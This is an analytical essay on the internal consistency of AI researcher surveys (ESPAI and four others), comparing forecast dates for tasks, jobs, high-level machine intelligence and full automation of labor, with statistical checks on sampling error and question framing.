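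When the same people date a job and then all jobs, the average date for the job is no later than the average for all jobs, or only slightly later. The date for AI researcher falls decades after the date for HLMI when separate random groups give the two dates. Most respondents who go through the jobs one by one seem to give late dates that are consistent with each other, but these conflict with the early HLMI dates from people who never saw the list.

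### How many individuals break the rule

If 70 respondents date full automation of labor (FAOL) 50 years after the automation of AI researchers and 30 date it 20 years before, the average still puts FAOL later and hides the 30 contradictory answers. Neither Grace and colleagues' preprint nor AI Impacts' pages on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions give the number of respondents who put a job later than FAOL, whether it was a job they were asked about or the one they named themselves as the last to be automated.

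Anyone could make that count. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers for 2022, and AI Impacts has done the same for 2023. Grace and colleagues' significance tests use a separate variable for each person's 50% answer on each of the four jobs, on the last job and on FAOL. The comparison therefore needs no fitted curves. For a respondent who answered in years, the rule is broken if

years to 50% for the job > years to 50% for FAOL

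and for a respondent who answered in probabilities, if

chance of the job within 20 years < chance of FAOL within 20 years

The same test works for the 10% and 90% answers and for the other periods. In 2023, 774 people estimated when FAOL would arrive. With that sample, the share who break the rule would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, or about 5 if each way of asking is analyzed separately.

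Five jobs with three answers each make 15 comparisons per person, so one typing error can make a coherent respondent count as a violator. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants (7%) contradicted themselves within one question by giving a chance that fell as the period got longer. The team removed those answers before the analysis. A useful count of violators would also exclude them and report how large the violations are, since dating a job two years after FAOL may be carelessness, but dating it 50 years after probably isn't.

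Ties are worth counting separately. A person who gives 100 years for both the last job and FAOL is coherent, but many such answers would suggest that people copied their date for the last job, and that their FAOL forecasts only reflect whichever job came to mind.

An analyst could also use the files to test whether careless respondents cause the conflict with HLMI. They would drop everyone who dated any job after FAOL, pool the remaining answers for AI researcher again, and compare the new date with HLMI. If the job still came decades later, carelessness about the order of jobs would not explain the conflict. It would be more interesting to count the people who dated a job after HLMI, but the files don't allow this because no respondent was asked about both.

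Repeat respondents could show whether the contradictions last. The 2022 team asked people who had taken part in 2016 the same questions again, so that it could compare their answers over time. If someone dated the automation of AI researchers later than full automation of labor (FAOL) in both years, a typing mistake would be an unlikely explanation.

### What moved between 2022 and 2023

These are the shifts in the trimmed means (averages without the most extreme answers) that Grace and colleagues computed for people who answered in years.

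| Milestone | Years closer in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Own "last" job | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The forecast for truck driver did not change in these answers, and forecasts for jobs that had been dated later tended to move further. The forecast for AI researcher came closer by 9 years more than the one for HLMI, so its lag probably shrank, while the forecast for surgeon came closer by nearly 7 years less than the one for HLMI. Both differences could be due to chance, since their margins of error are about 14 and 7.5 years, respectively, but they match the order of the pooled shifts on the journal article's chart.

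ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched between these two surveys, which were about 15 months apart. In that time, the date by which respondents expected their own job to be automated shifted by 22 years, which suggests that they did not hold the earlier view firmly. The same is true of the dates for FAOL and the last job, which shifted even more. The HLMI date shifted by fewer years, but it was also closer to begin with.

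AI researcher was also the job that respondents skipped most often. When asked how many years it would take before AI could do this job, 90.3% answered, the lowest answer rate in the 2023 survey. Respondents who thought AI would never be able to do the job could write "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, so they didn't have to skip the question. The question's difficulty or people's feelings about it may better explain the skipping, but the team didn't ask why.

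Skipped answers could hardly account for a lag of 50 years. Suppose the pooled forecast from those who answered reaches 50% in some year. The true figure would be about 45% if everyone who skipped the question would have given that year a 0% chance, and about 55% if they would all have given 100%. If the forecast rises by 0.4 points a year, as FAOL's did in 2016, a difference of five points would move the date for AI researcher by about 12 years in that half of the sample.

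## Tasks dated later than all tasks

Respondents date almost every task before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although they date some jobs decades after it. Across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics is the only task with a pooled 50% date later than HLMI. The 2023 respondents put it three years after HLMI.

| Edition | Tasks on the list | HLMI, 50% year | Tasks later than HLMI |
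|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32 | 2061 | 0 |
| 2022 | 32 | 2060 | 0 |
| 2023 | 39 | 2047 | 1 |

Grace and colleagues list 2016 forecasts for 32 single tasks at the end of their 2017 paper. Twenty of the tasks were forecast to be at most ten years away, and only three more than 20 years away: proving publishable theorems (43.4 years), matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest for young mathematicians (33.8 years), and writing a New York Times best-seller (33 years). All three were forecast to come before HLMI, which was put at 45 years away.

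For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give the dates only in a chart in the journal article. Of the 32 tasks, 31 are on the chart's near-term scale, so their dates fall before about 2040, some 20 years ahead of HLMI. The theorem task, the only other one, was also dated before HLMI, as a calculation below shows.

In 2023, six tasks were more than ten years away:

| Milestone | Years from 2023 | 50% year |
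|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | 27 | 2050 |
| HLMI | 24 | 2047 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |

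(In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that all but four tasks fall within ten years, but then list these six. The journal article has the correct number.)

The one late task isn't a strict violation, because human mathematicians nearly always fail at such problems too. It is one of seven tasks that the team added in 2023. None of the 32 tasks that appear in all three editions is a violation in any edition, so the count rose from zero to one because the list grew. An unsolved problem might well have been dated later than HLMI in 2016 too, if anyone had asked about one.

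The machine-learning study is the task closest to the respondents' own work, and it is dated five years before HLMI, while the job of AI researcher is very probably dated after HLMI. AI Impacts warns about this difference between tasks and jobs in its notes on the 2016 results. The 2017 paper's timeline shows the task "math research" alongside the job "AI researcher", so a reader could conclude that respondents find AI research harder than mathematics. A question about a job called "math researcher" should have produced a later date than the task did.

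### The theorem task

The theorem task comes closest to a real violation. The machine must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals, and it must also come up with those theorems itself. The wording was the same in 2016 and 2023. Mathematicians do this for a living, so HLMI implies that machines can do it too.

| Edition and measure | Theorem task | HLMI | Order |
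|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, pooled | 2059 | 2061 | Task earlier, but close |
| 2016, median years to a 50% chance | 50 | 40 | Task later |
| 2016, median chance within 20 years | 20% | 10% | Task earlier |
| 2022, pooled | 2035 to 2057 (estimate) | 2060 | Task earlier |
| 2023, pooled | 2045 | 2047 | Task earlier, but close |

The 2022 estimate follows from two numbers that Grace and colleagues give for the 32 shared tasks. Between 2022 and 2023 the dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. If one task had moved very far, it would have pushed the standard deviation up by itself. Among n numbers with standard deviation s, none can lie further from the average than

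s × (n − 1)/√n = 2.0 × 31/√32 ≈ 11 years

The theorem task's date therefore moved at most 12 years earlier or 10 years later. It was 2045 in the 2023 survey, so it must have been between 2035 and 2057 in the 2022 survey, which is before that survey's date for HLMI.

### Answers in years and answers in probabilities

The theorem task comes later than HLMI in one half of the 2016 sample and earlier in the other. These are the medians from AI Impacts for HLMI and the three latest tasks. The first three columns of numbers come from respondents who answered in years, and the last three from those who answered in probabilities.

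| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Putnam competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Best-seller | 10 | 30 | 50 | 1% | 25% | 62.5% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |

Among people who answered in years, the theorem task reaches a 50% chance ten years after HLMI. But it reaches 10% five years before HLMI and 90% ten years before, so the order is wrong only at 50%. None of the other 31 tasks comes later than HLMI at any of these three points, though the Putnam competition ties with it at 10%.

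Among people who answered in probabilities, no task has a lower chance than HLMI within 10 or 20 years. The best-seller ties with HLMI at 1% within 10 years, while the theorem task has a clearly higher chance than HLMI at both points. The last column is harder to compare because the HLMI question stops at 40 years. Linear interpolation between the theorem task's 20% at year 20 and 40% at year 50 gives about 33% at year 40, just above the 30% for HLMI.

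Respondents date the theorem task later than HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing but not in the fixed-years framing. The task's 50% date is roughly 50 years or somewhat more in both, while HLMI's moves from 40 years with fixed probabilities to well beyond 40 with fixed years. The fixed-years framing delays HLMI enough more than the task to reverse their order. Respondents date the job of AI researcher later than HLMI in both framings.

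For 2023, Grace and colleagues print the task dates only for both framings combined, so the right comparison is with the combined 24 years for HLMI. Using the HLMI date from just one framing gives a misleading count:

| HLMI date used | Tasks later than HLMI |
|---|---|
| 17 years (fixed probabilities) | 3, with house wiring tied |
| 24 years (combined) | 1 |
| 34 years (fixed years) | 0 |

The framing doubled the time to HLMI. If it also doubled the time to the theorem task, a combined date of 22 years would correspond to about 16 years among people who answered in years and 31 among the rest, and the task would come before HLMI in both halves. If the framing affected the task less, as in 2016, the order could differ between the halves. For example, dates of 19 and 26 years would also fit a combined date of about 22, but would put the task after HLMI among people who answered in years. The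 anonymised 2023 answers would show which is right.

### Which gaps could be chance

Most tasks have forecast dates so much earlier than HLMI's that small samples don't matter. In 2016, only 24 answers covered the task of beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2. The pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 6 years, and a less than 10% chance of reaching HLMI by then. Even in the worst case, sampling error could explain only about half of that difference.

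For the three latest tasks in 2016, chance matters a great deal. Thirty-one people dated the theorem task, and 259 answered about HLMI. By the standard-error formula, chance could explain up to

2 × √(50²/31 + 50²/259) ≈ 19 percentage points

The pooled probability of HLMI rose by about one percentage point a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so the task's lead of 1.6 years over HLMI corresponds to about 2 percentage points. The survey can't show whether researchers as a whole would have put the task or HLMI first. Even the leads of 11 years for the Putnam competition and 12 years for the best-seller correspond to at most about 13 percentage points, and only 45 people dated the first task and 27 the second. The true number of violations in 2016 could therefore have been anywhere from zero to three.

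The ten-year lag among people who answered in years is no more reliable. About half of the 31 respondents would have answered that way, so the median of 50 years is based on roughly 15 answers. If only 40% of all AI researchers would answer 50 years or more, the true median would be below 50, but a random group of 15 would still give a median of at least 50 about one time in five.

In 2023, chance could explain a difference of up to 7 percentage points between the forecasts for a task and for HLMI. The unsolved problem was dated three years later than HLMI, which is equivalent to between 1.5 and 6 points, based on Adamczewski's figures for how fast the HLMI forecast rises around 2047. The theorem task was dated two years earlier than HLMI, which is equivalent to between 1 and 4 points. Either difference could be due to which respondents happened to get which question, so the larger sample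 might have shown zero, one or two tasks dated later than HLMI.

The machine-learning paper and house wiring have safer leads of 5 and 7 years, which correspond to roughly 2 to 9 points and 3 to 13 points respectively. The limit of 7 points is also a worst case. It would fall to just under 5 if the standard deviation were 35 points instead of 50. AI researchers therefore probably do date house wiring before HLMI, but even this isn't certain.

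### How HLMI caught up with the hardest tasks

A task can become a violation without anyone growing more pessimistic about it, if the forecast date for the general milestone moves earlier by more than the task's date does.

Between 2022 and 2023 the pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 shared tasks moved by an average of 1.0 year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues also give the change in each task's trimmed mean, using only answers given in years. This table shows HLMI, four of the harder tasks that came closer by the most or nearly the most, and the two tasks that were furthest away in 2023.

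| Milestone | Years closer in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Best-seller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Questions without definite answers | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| 5-kilometre race on two legs | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Putnam competition | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Equations of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

No task's forecast moved closer by even half as many years as HLMI's. Most tasks were too close to move as far as HLMI did, since a task eight years away can't come 13 years closer. In 2023, 30 of the 32 shared tasks were at most ten years away. HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, a cut of about a third, and the same proportional cut would bring a task nine years away only three years closer. The small average shift is therefore weak evidence that respondents changed their minds about HLMI but not about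 tasks.

The theorem task is the exception, because its date was far enough away to move with HLMI's but didn't. The task lost 12.6 years relative to HLMI, give or take about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the pooled date was as stable as these answers, it was also around 2045 in the 2022 edition, and the task's lead over HLMI would have shrunk from about 15 years to two in a single edition.

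From 2016 to 2023, however, the dates for the theorem task and HLMI both moved 14 years earlier, from 2059 to 2045 for the task and from 2061 to 2047 for HLMI. Nearly all of the change for HLMI came after 2022. Most of the change for the task seems to have come before then, although the range of the 2022 estimate is too wide to be sure. These revisions make it hard to argue that researchers have a fixed idea of when machines will do mathematics.

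The dates for easier tasks moved later. Grace and colleagues compared new dates for 18 of the tasks with those from 2016 and found that three had moved earlier and 15 later. The three are almost certainly the theorem, Putnam competition and best-seller tasks, which had the latest dates in 2016 and earlier ones in both later surveys. Many of the other 2016 dates soon passed. Respondents in 2016 put folding laundry 5.6 years away, at about the start of 2022, so when the team asked again in summer 2022, almost any new forecast had to be later.

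By the end of 2024, the forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, according to Portfolio. If the tasks had kept their 2023 dates, the unsolved problem would now be dated eight years after HLMI and the theorem task three years after. The machine-learning paper would have the same date as HLMI, and house wiring would still be two years earlier. For the theorem task to be dated no later than HLMI, its date had to move at least three years earlier in 14 months, after hardly moving in the previous 15. Portfolio gives no dates for single tasks in the 2024 edition, so its coverage doesn't show whether this happened.

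A three-year lag would make the theorem task the first task implied by HLMI to have a later pooled date than HLMI itself, but the violation would be small. If each of the 1,580 analysed respondents dated four of 39 tasks, about 160 people would have dated this one. Chance could then explain a difference of up to 8 or 9 points, and a three-year lag probably corresponds to a smaller difference than that.

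### What a two-year lead implies

Dates in the right order can still be hard to believe together. If HLMI implies a task, the chance that machines can do everything, given that they can do this task, is

P(HLMI by year t) / P(task by year t)

The pooled 2023 forecast put the chance that machines could prove publishable theorems by 2045 at 50%. On Adamczewski's figures, it put the chance of HLMI by then at 46% to 49%. Dividing the second chance by the first shows that someone who held both forecasts would have to be 92% to 98% sure that, if machines can prove publishable theorems by 2045, they can also wire houses, perform surgery and do everything else people do for a living, and do it more cheaply.

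The result for house wiring is similar but less extreme. House wiring reaches a 50% chance in 2040, when HLMI has a chance of roughly 37 to 47%, so the chance of HLMI given that a robot can wire a house is between 74 and 93%. It's not obvious why a robot that can wire a house from a one-sentence instruction should make theorem proving and surgery so likely by the same year.

For the hardest tasks, the problem is therefore larger than the count of violations suggests.

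However, the forecasts for a task and for HLMI are averages over largely different people, so the conditional chance applies to a hypothetical respondent who holds both average forecasts. Individual respondents may have put a wider gap between the two dates or reversed their order.

### People who dated both

Everyone who dated HLMI also dated some tasks, so the survey data allow a direct test. In 2023, about 62% of respondents dated HLMI. If each task went to a similar mix of people, roughly 150 respondents dated both HLMI and the theorem task, and another 150 or so dated both HLMI and the unsolved problem. In the 2016 survey, only about 23 people would have dated both HLMI and the theorem task.

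Neither Grace and colleagues nor AI Impacts report how often one person's task dates conflict with that person's HLMI date. If the two groups hold similar views, though, the pooled forecasts limit how coherent respondents can be. In 2045 the average chance for theorems is only 1 to 4 points higher than the average for HLMI. If half of the respondents sensibly gave theorems a 20-point lead, the other half would have to put theorems 12 to 18 points behind HLMI, on average. So either nearly everyone sees the two as almost equally likely, or a good number of people incoherently give theorems a lower chance than HLMI.

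An analyst could use the published answers to find out which it is, by comparing each person's answers for the task and for HLMI, as in the test for jobs and full automation of labor. Each person saw the same framing for both questions, so the framing can't create a false conflict.

With four tasks each, the 1,714 people who dated HLMI would supply nearly 6,900 comparisons. Hardly anyone can sincerely believe that machines will do every job before they can play new levels of Angry Birds, a simple video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, so the share of people who date Angry Birds after HLMI would measure carelessness and misreading. If 5% did so and 35% dated publishable theorems after HLMI, most of the conflicts over theorems would need another explanation.

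## Nested questions in surveys by other teams

Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) dated the job of AI researcher decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but nearly all single tasks before it. Four surveys by other teams also contain questions in which one answer limits another. None of them asked respondents to date a whole occupation, so they can't show whether the largest ESPAI violation would recur elsewhere. In the two surveys that collected comparable dates, respondents dated no specific item later than the general milestone.

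Those two are in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked which jobs were at risk. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected economic forecasts and checked them for contradictions.

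| Survey | Fielded | Respondents | General milestone | Specific items | Any dated later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists, 548 non-experts | A computer can do most professions as well as a typical human | 70 occupations, at risk within two decades or not | No dates for the jobs |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 people at AI conferences | AI can do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical human | 50% and 90% of the same tasks | No |
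| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker | 22 single tasks | No, in the raw answers |
| Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | 159 experts and forecasters, 401 members of the public | None; three scenarios for AI in 2030 | Economic forecasts overall and within each scenario | No dates |

### More than 90% of tasks

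Zhang and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks were those listed in O*NET, a database of the work done in existing occupations. In the pooled forecast, this milestone had a 50% chance of being reached by 2060, 41 years after the survey.

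A 90% threshold allows some tasks to be automated after the milestone. If the list had 10,000 tasks, machines could still fail at up to 999 of them when the milestone arrived. Someone who expects mathematics to be among those 999 can date publishable theorems to 2100 without contradicting their earlier date for the milestone.

The threshold doesn't free a forecaster from all limits, though. Once the milestone has arrived, machines can do at least 90% of the tasks, so for a task drawn at random from the list

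P(task by year t) ≥ 0.9 × P(milestone by year t)

If the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached by 2060, the tasks must have an average chance of at least 45% by then. A forecaster can give almost no chance to a few hard tasks, but not to most of the list.

Some of the 22 tasks could also come late because they require more than the median worker can do. The median novelist never reaches the New York Times best-seller list, so a machine could write better novels than that person and still not produce a best-seller. Zhang and colleagues also asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check that more easily than feasibility. A feasible task may then come late because nobody tries it. They suggest this as one possible reason why no machine had yet beaten the best players of Angry Birds.

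No task was dated later than the milestone. Among people who answered in years, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for proving publishable theorems, 15 for writing a best-seller, and 12.5 for both the Putnam competition and finding the equations of a virtual world. It was at most 10 years for the other 18 tasks.

Comparing these answers with 41 years isn't quite fair, because that figure combines answers to both ways of asking, and people who answer in years give earlier dates. In their regression, Zhang and colleagues estimate that answering in years changes the logarithm of the number of years by −0.57. That makes the milestone about 43% nearer (e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57), although they describe the reduction as 57%. If 41 years lies midway between the two groups on the logarithmic scale, people who answered in years put the milestone about 31 years away, still well after the theorems.

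In the 2016 ESPAI, the median answer in years was 50 for theorems, ten years later than for HLMI. In 2019 the median for theorems was lower, and it no longer came after the one for HLMI. But the mean for theorems fell only from 41.9 years to 39.9, so the drop in the median may only reflect who happened to get the question. Twenty people answered it in years in 2019, and at least five of them said 50 years or more.

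Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people who gave later dates for human-level machine intelligence gave later dates for the individual tasks. They found no significant correlation (p-values of 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the test). This is odd if people base both answers on one view of how fast AI is progressing. But each person dated only three tasks, and the guesses were noisy enough that the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

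### The respondents from 2016

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. These 49 again received the ESPAI's definition, which covers *every* task. Their pooled date moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift this large could easily be chance in so small a group.

The answers also shifted in opposite directions depending on how the question was asked. Among the 27 who answered in years, the median time to a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which means an earlier date. Among the 22 who answered in probabilities, the mean chance within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%, which means a later date.

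In 2019, the recontacted group dated "every task" to 2076, and the new respondents dated "more than 90%" to 2060. The stricter definition got the later date, as it should, and no respondent saw both definitions, so nobody could have adjusted one date to fit the other. But the recontacted group may have given a later date because its members were more cautious. Among the people recontacted, researchers who took their first degree in Asia, who tend to give early dates, made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't.

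The recontacted group is too small to show anything about single tasks. Only one person gave a date in years for the best-seller, which was 70 years. That is later than the group's date for HLMI, but the same person may have put HLMI later still. Two people dated publishable theorems in years, one at 3.5 and the other at 40.

### Thresholds on successive pages

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI would be able to match a typical human at 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For 90% and 99%, they asked about many separate systems working collectively and about one broadly capable system. These are the forecast numbers of years until a 50% chance of reaching each threshold.

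| Milestone | Median | Mean | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 25 | 65 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 | 61 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 50 | 78 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 | 106 | 15 |

In both the medians and the pooled forecasts, harder milestones never come before easier ones. The number of people who answered "never" also doesn't fall as the milestone gets harder.

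The mean dates are in the wrong order in one case. If one system can do 90% of tasks, then AI can do 90% of tasks, yet the mean date for one system is four years earlier. This could be because Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any forecast beyond 5,000 years as "never" and left it out. Someone who expected separate systems to reach 90% in 1,000 years and one system to do so in 10,000 would be consistent, but only their first answer would count. With around 150 answers, it would raise the mean for separate systems by more than six years.

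The correct order of the medians is weak evidence of coherent beliefs, because the thresholds appeared in ascending order on successive pages. A respondent who has just given 25 years for 90% of tasks only has to give a larger number for 99%. The answers show that AI researchers understand that 99% is harder than 90% and will respect this when they see both, but not that they would say 50 years if asked about 99% alone. To find that out, a survey team would have to ask a separate random group about each threshold.

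Respondents gave slightly inconsistent answers when the question format changed. Before being asked when AI would reach certain thresholds, they estimated what share of tasks it could do at fixed times. The median estimates were 21.5% immediately, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% after about 7.5 years, but when asked directly for that date, the same people gave a median of 10 years. Rounding could explain much of this 2.5-year gap, but the page layout didn't help respondents compare the two answers.

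### Jobs at risk

Walsh asked each respondent which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. He then asked when a computer would match or beat a typical person in most professions.

| Group | Occupations at risk, mean | 50% year for most professions |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 of 70 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 31.1 of 70 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 of 70 | 2039 |

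These answers can't reveal a violation. If a respondent thinks an occupation is safe until 2037, that gives only a lower limit, not a date. "At risk" has no stated probability, and some respondents may have been thinking of layoffs rather than what machines could do. Even exact dates wouldn't help much, because "most professions" needn't include any particular one.

The numbers can still be compared loosely. "Most" means more than half, or at least 36 of the 70 occupations. The non-experts marked just over half as at risk by 2037 and expected machines to do most professions by 2039, so their answers fit closely. The AI experts marked 44% as at risk by 2037 and gave a date of 2061 for most professions, which is also consistent. The fit is only limited evidence that the answers agree, because the 70 occupations aren't a fair sample of all work. They come from a study by Carl Frey and Michael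 Osborne, whose panel picked occupations it could classify with confidence.

Walsh also found that people who gave later dates for most professions marked fewer occupations as at risk, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no such link for tasks. The difference may be due to method. Errors largely cancel out across Walsh's 70 judgments, but not across three task dates. Walsh's respondents had also just thought about the 70 jobs when they dated the general milestone.

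### Nearly the same date for three definitions

Between 2016 and 2019, three groups of AI researchers gave almost the same date for general milestones of very different difficulty. The ESPAI respondents put "every task" at 2061, Walsh's AI experts put "most professions" at 2061, and the new respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey put "more than 90% of tasks" at 2060. By contrast, the people who saw several thresholds side by side expected 99% to take twice as many years to reach as 90%.

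The groups attended different conferences, and the teams combined the answers differently, so the match is partly luck. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, the 2016 date becomes 2058. Still, the match suggests that people who see only one general milestone give much the same date however much work it covers.

The answers in years show the same pattern. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which asked for all dates in this form, the median for 99% of tasks was 50 years. The median for every task was only 40 years, both in the 2016 ESPAI and among the respondents recontacted in 2019. A milestone that covers every task, and also requires machines to be cheaper, should come later than one that covers 99%. Differences between the samples probably don't explain the reversed order, since more than a quarter of Gruetzemacher's respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, and they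 gave earlier dates than the rest.

This is the closest parallel to the ESPAI pattern in the other surveys, but half of the comparison still relies on the ESPAI definition.

### Coherence checks in the economic survey

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and the general public. Respondents forecast US economic figures for 2030 and 2050. They gave one forecast overall and one for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid.

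One pair of questions resembles the ESPAI's. In one, respondents estimated the chance that by 2030 a household robot could reliably do at least four of five chores, such as laundry and cooking. In the other, they chose among scenarios, and the rapid one describes robots that do housework better than most people. But respondents chose the scenario that fitted best on balance, so they could pick the rapid one for its software and still doubt the robots.

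The economic forecasts allow a strict test of coherence. Because the three scenarios cover every possibility, a person's overall forecast must lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. If someone expects economic growth of 2% in the slow scenario, 3% in the moderate one and 4% in the rapid one, an overall forecast of 5% is incoherent, whatever chance they give each scenario. Respondents gave medians, and the rule holds for those too. For any value above all three scenario medians, growth has at least an even chance of being lower in each scenario, and therefore overall.

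Karger and colleagues checked six other things too:

- whether the overall forecast was far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their chances
- whether the moderate forecast lay between the slow and the rapid one
- whether AI progress pushed the figure in the opposite direction from the one that over 85% of respondents expected
- whether it pushed the figure in different directions in 2030 and 2050
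- whether a forecast was wildly implausible, such as growth of more than 30% a year
- whether unemployment and the shares of three kinds of work added up to more than 100%

Most of these checks catch typing errors and unusual views, which aren't necessarily contradictions. The team wrote to the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, told them they could keep their forecasts, and offered $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. It didn't write to members of the public. It then excluded only the forecasts that still broke the strict rule. The table shows how many people remained for two of the economic figures.

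| Group | All respondents | Left for economic growth | Left for labor force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

Between 7% and 13% of each expert group dropped out even after a chance to correct mistakes, so the share that failed at first was probably higher. Among the public, who had no such chance, 35% dropped out on the growth questions and 44% on the participation questions. These percentages include anyone who failed for either year.

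The results hardly changed. Economists' median growth forecast stayed at 2.5% a year for both dates, and their forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The largest change in the growth forecasts was half a percentage point, for superforecasters and the public in the rapid scenario for 2050. No group's median forecast for labor force participation moved by much more than one point. The public is the cleanest test because its results changed only through exclusion. Excluding 44% of its members moved its participation forecasts by at most 0.7 points.

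A large minority can therefore contradict themselves without much effect on the typical answer. The same might be true of the ESPAI. If so, dropping everyone who dated a job after full automation of labor would not change the late date for AI researcher much. But excluding people could matter more in the ESPAI, because dates for the last jobs to be automated differ by centuries, while forecasts of economic growth differ by a few percentage points.

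## Why the specific dates come out later

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents date full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. In the preprint they suggest five possible causes:

- Respondents may not think of an occupation as a set of tasks.
- They may picture physical work when they think about occupations, but not when they think about tasks.
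- They may date an occupation by when employers will hand it over to machines, although the question is about when machines could do it.
- Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.
- Only the people who date FAOL think through specific occupations first.

The ideas about physical work and adoption come from the team's experience testing the questions on people. Grace and colleagues leave both out of the journal article without explaining why. The 2026 paper on the fourth edition doesn't narrow the list down, according to Portfolio.

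A good explanation also has to fit the dates for individual jobs. In the journal article's chart of the 2023 forecasts, which orders the milestones from earliest to latest, truck driver falls between two tasks that are both forecast to be 12 years away, and retail salesperson comes slightly earlier. Surgeon, AI researcher and FAOL come after HLMI, in that order. So whatever delays the dates affects some jobs a lot and others hardly at all.

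### The same work as a task and as a job

In 2023 the team asked about AI research in two ways. In the task version, a machine receives a research question, runs the study and writes the paper. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2042.

In the job version, respondents said when machines could fully take over the occupation of AI researcher. That date fell after 2053, because it was later than the date for surgeon, and probably before 2100, because it was about 2110 in 2016 and moved at least 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The job therefore comes at least 11 years after the paper, and perhaps more than 50. If the true gap is near the lower end, chance could account for much of it. But the 2016 answers show a similar gap of about 50 years between proving publishable theorems and the job of AI researcher.

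The task is something respondents do for a living, but it differs from the job in several ways:

| | Machine-learning paper | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | A human | Part of the job |
| Standard | Good enough for a leading conference | Better than human researchers |
| Cost | Any | Lower than a human's |
| How often | Once seems to be enough | Year after year |

Having to choose the research question probably doesn't explain a gap of decades. In the theorem task, the machine has to come up with the theorems itself and "routinely" prove publishable ones, yet respondents dated that task to 2045, only three years after the machine-learning paper. Choosing the question could explain the gap only if respondents thought a good research direction in machine learning was *much* harder to recognise than a good theorem.

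The higher standard and the lower cost don't explain the gap either. HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task, including machine-learning studies, and respondents dated it to 2047. If being better and cheaper took decades longer than being good enough, respondents should also have dated HLMI decades after the paper, but they dated it five years after.

The remaining possible explanations are the word "occupation" itself and the other jobs listed next to AI researcher. Respondents asked about an occupation may think of everything a colleague does in a year. An AI researcher supervises students, reviews other people's papers, raises money for computers and takes the blame when a project fails. Few people would list taking the blame as a task, but they might well count it as part of the job.

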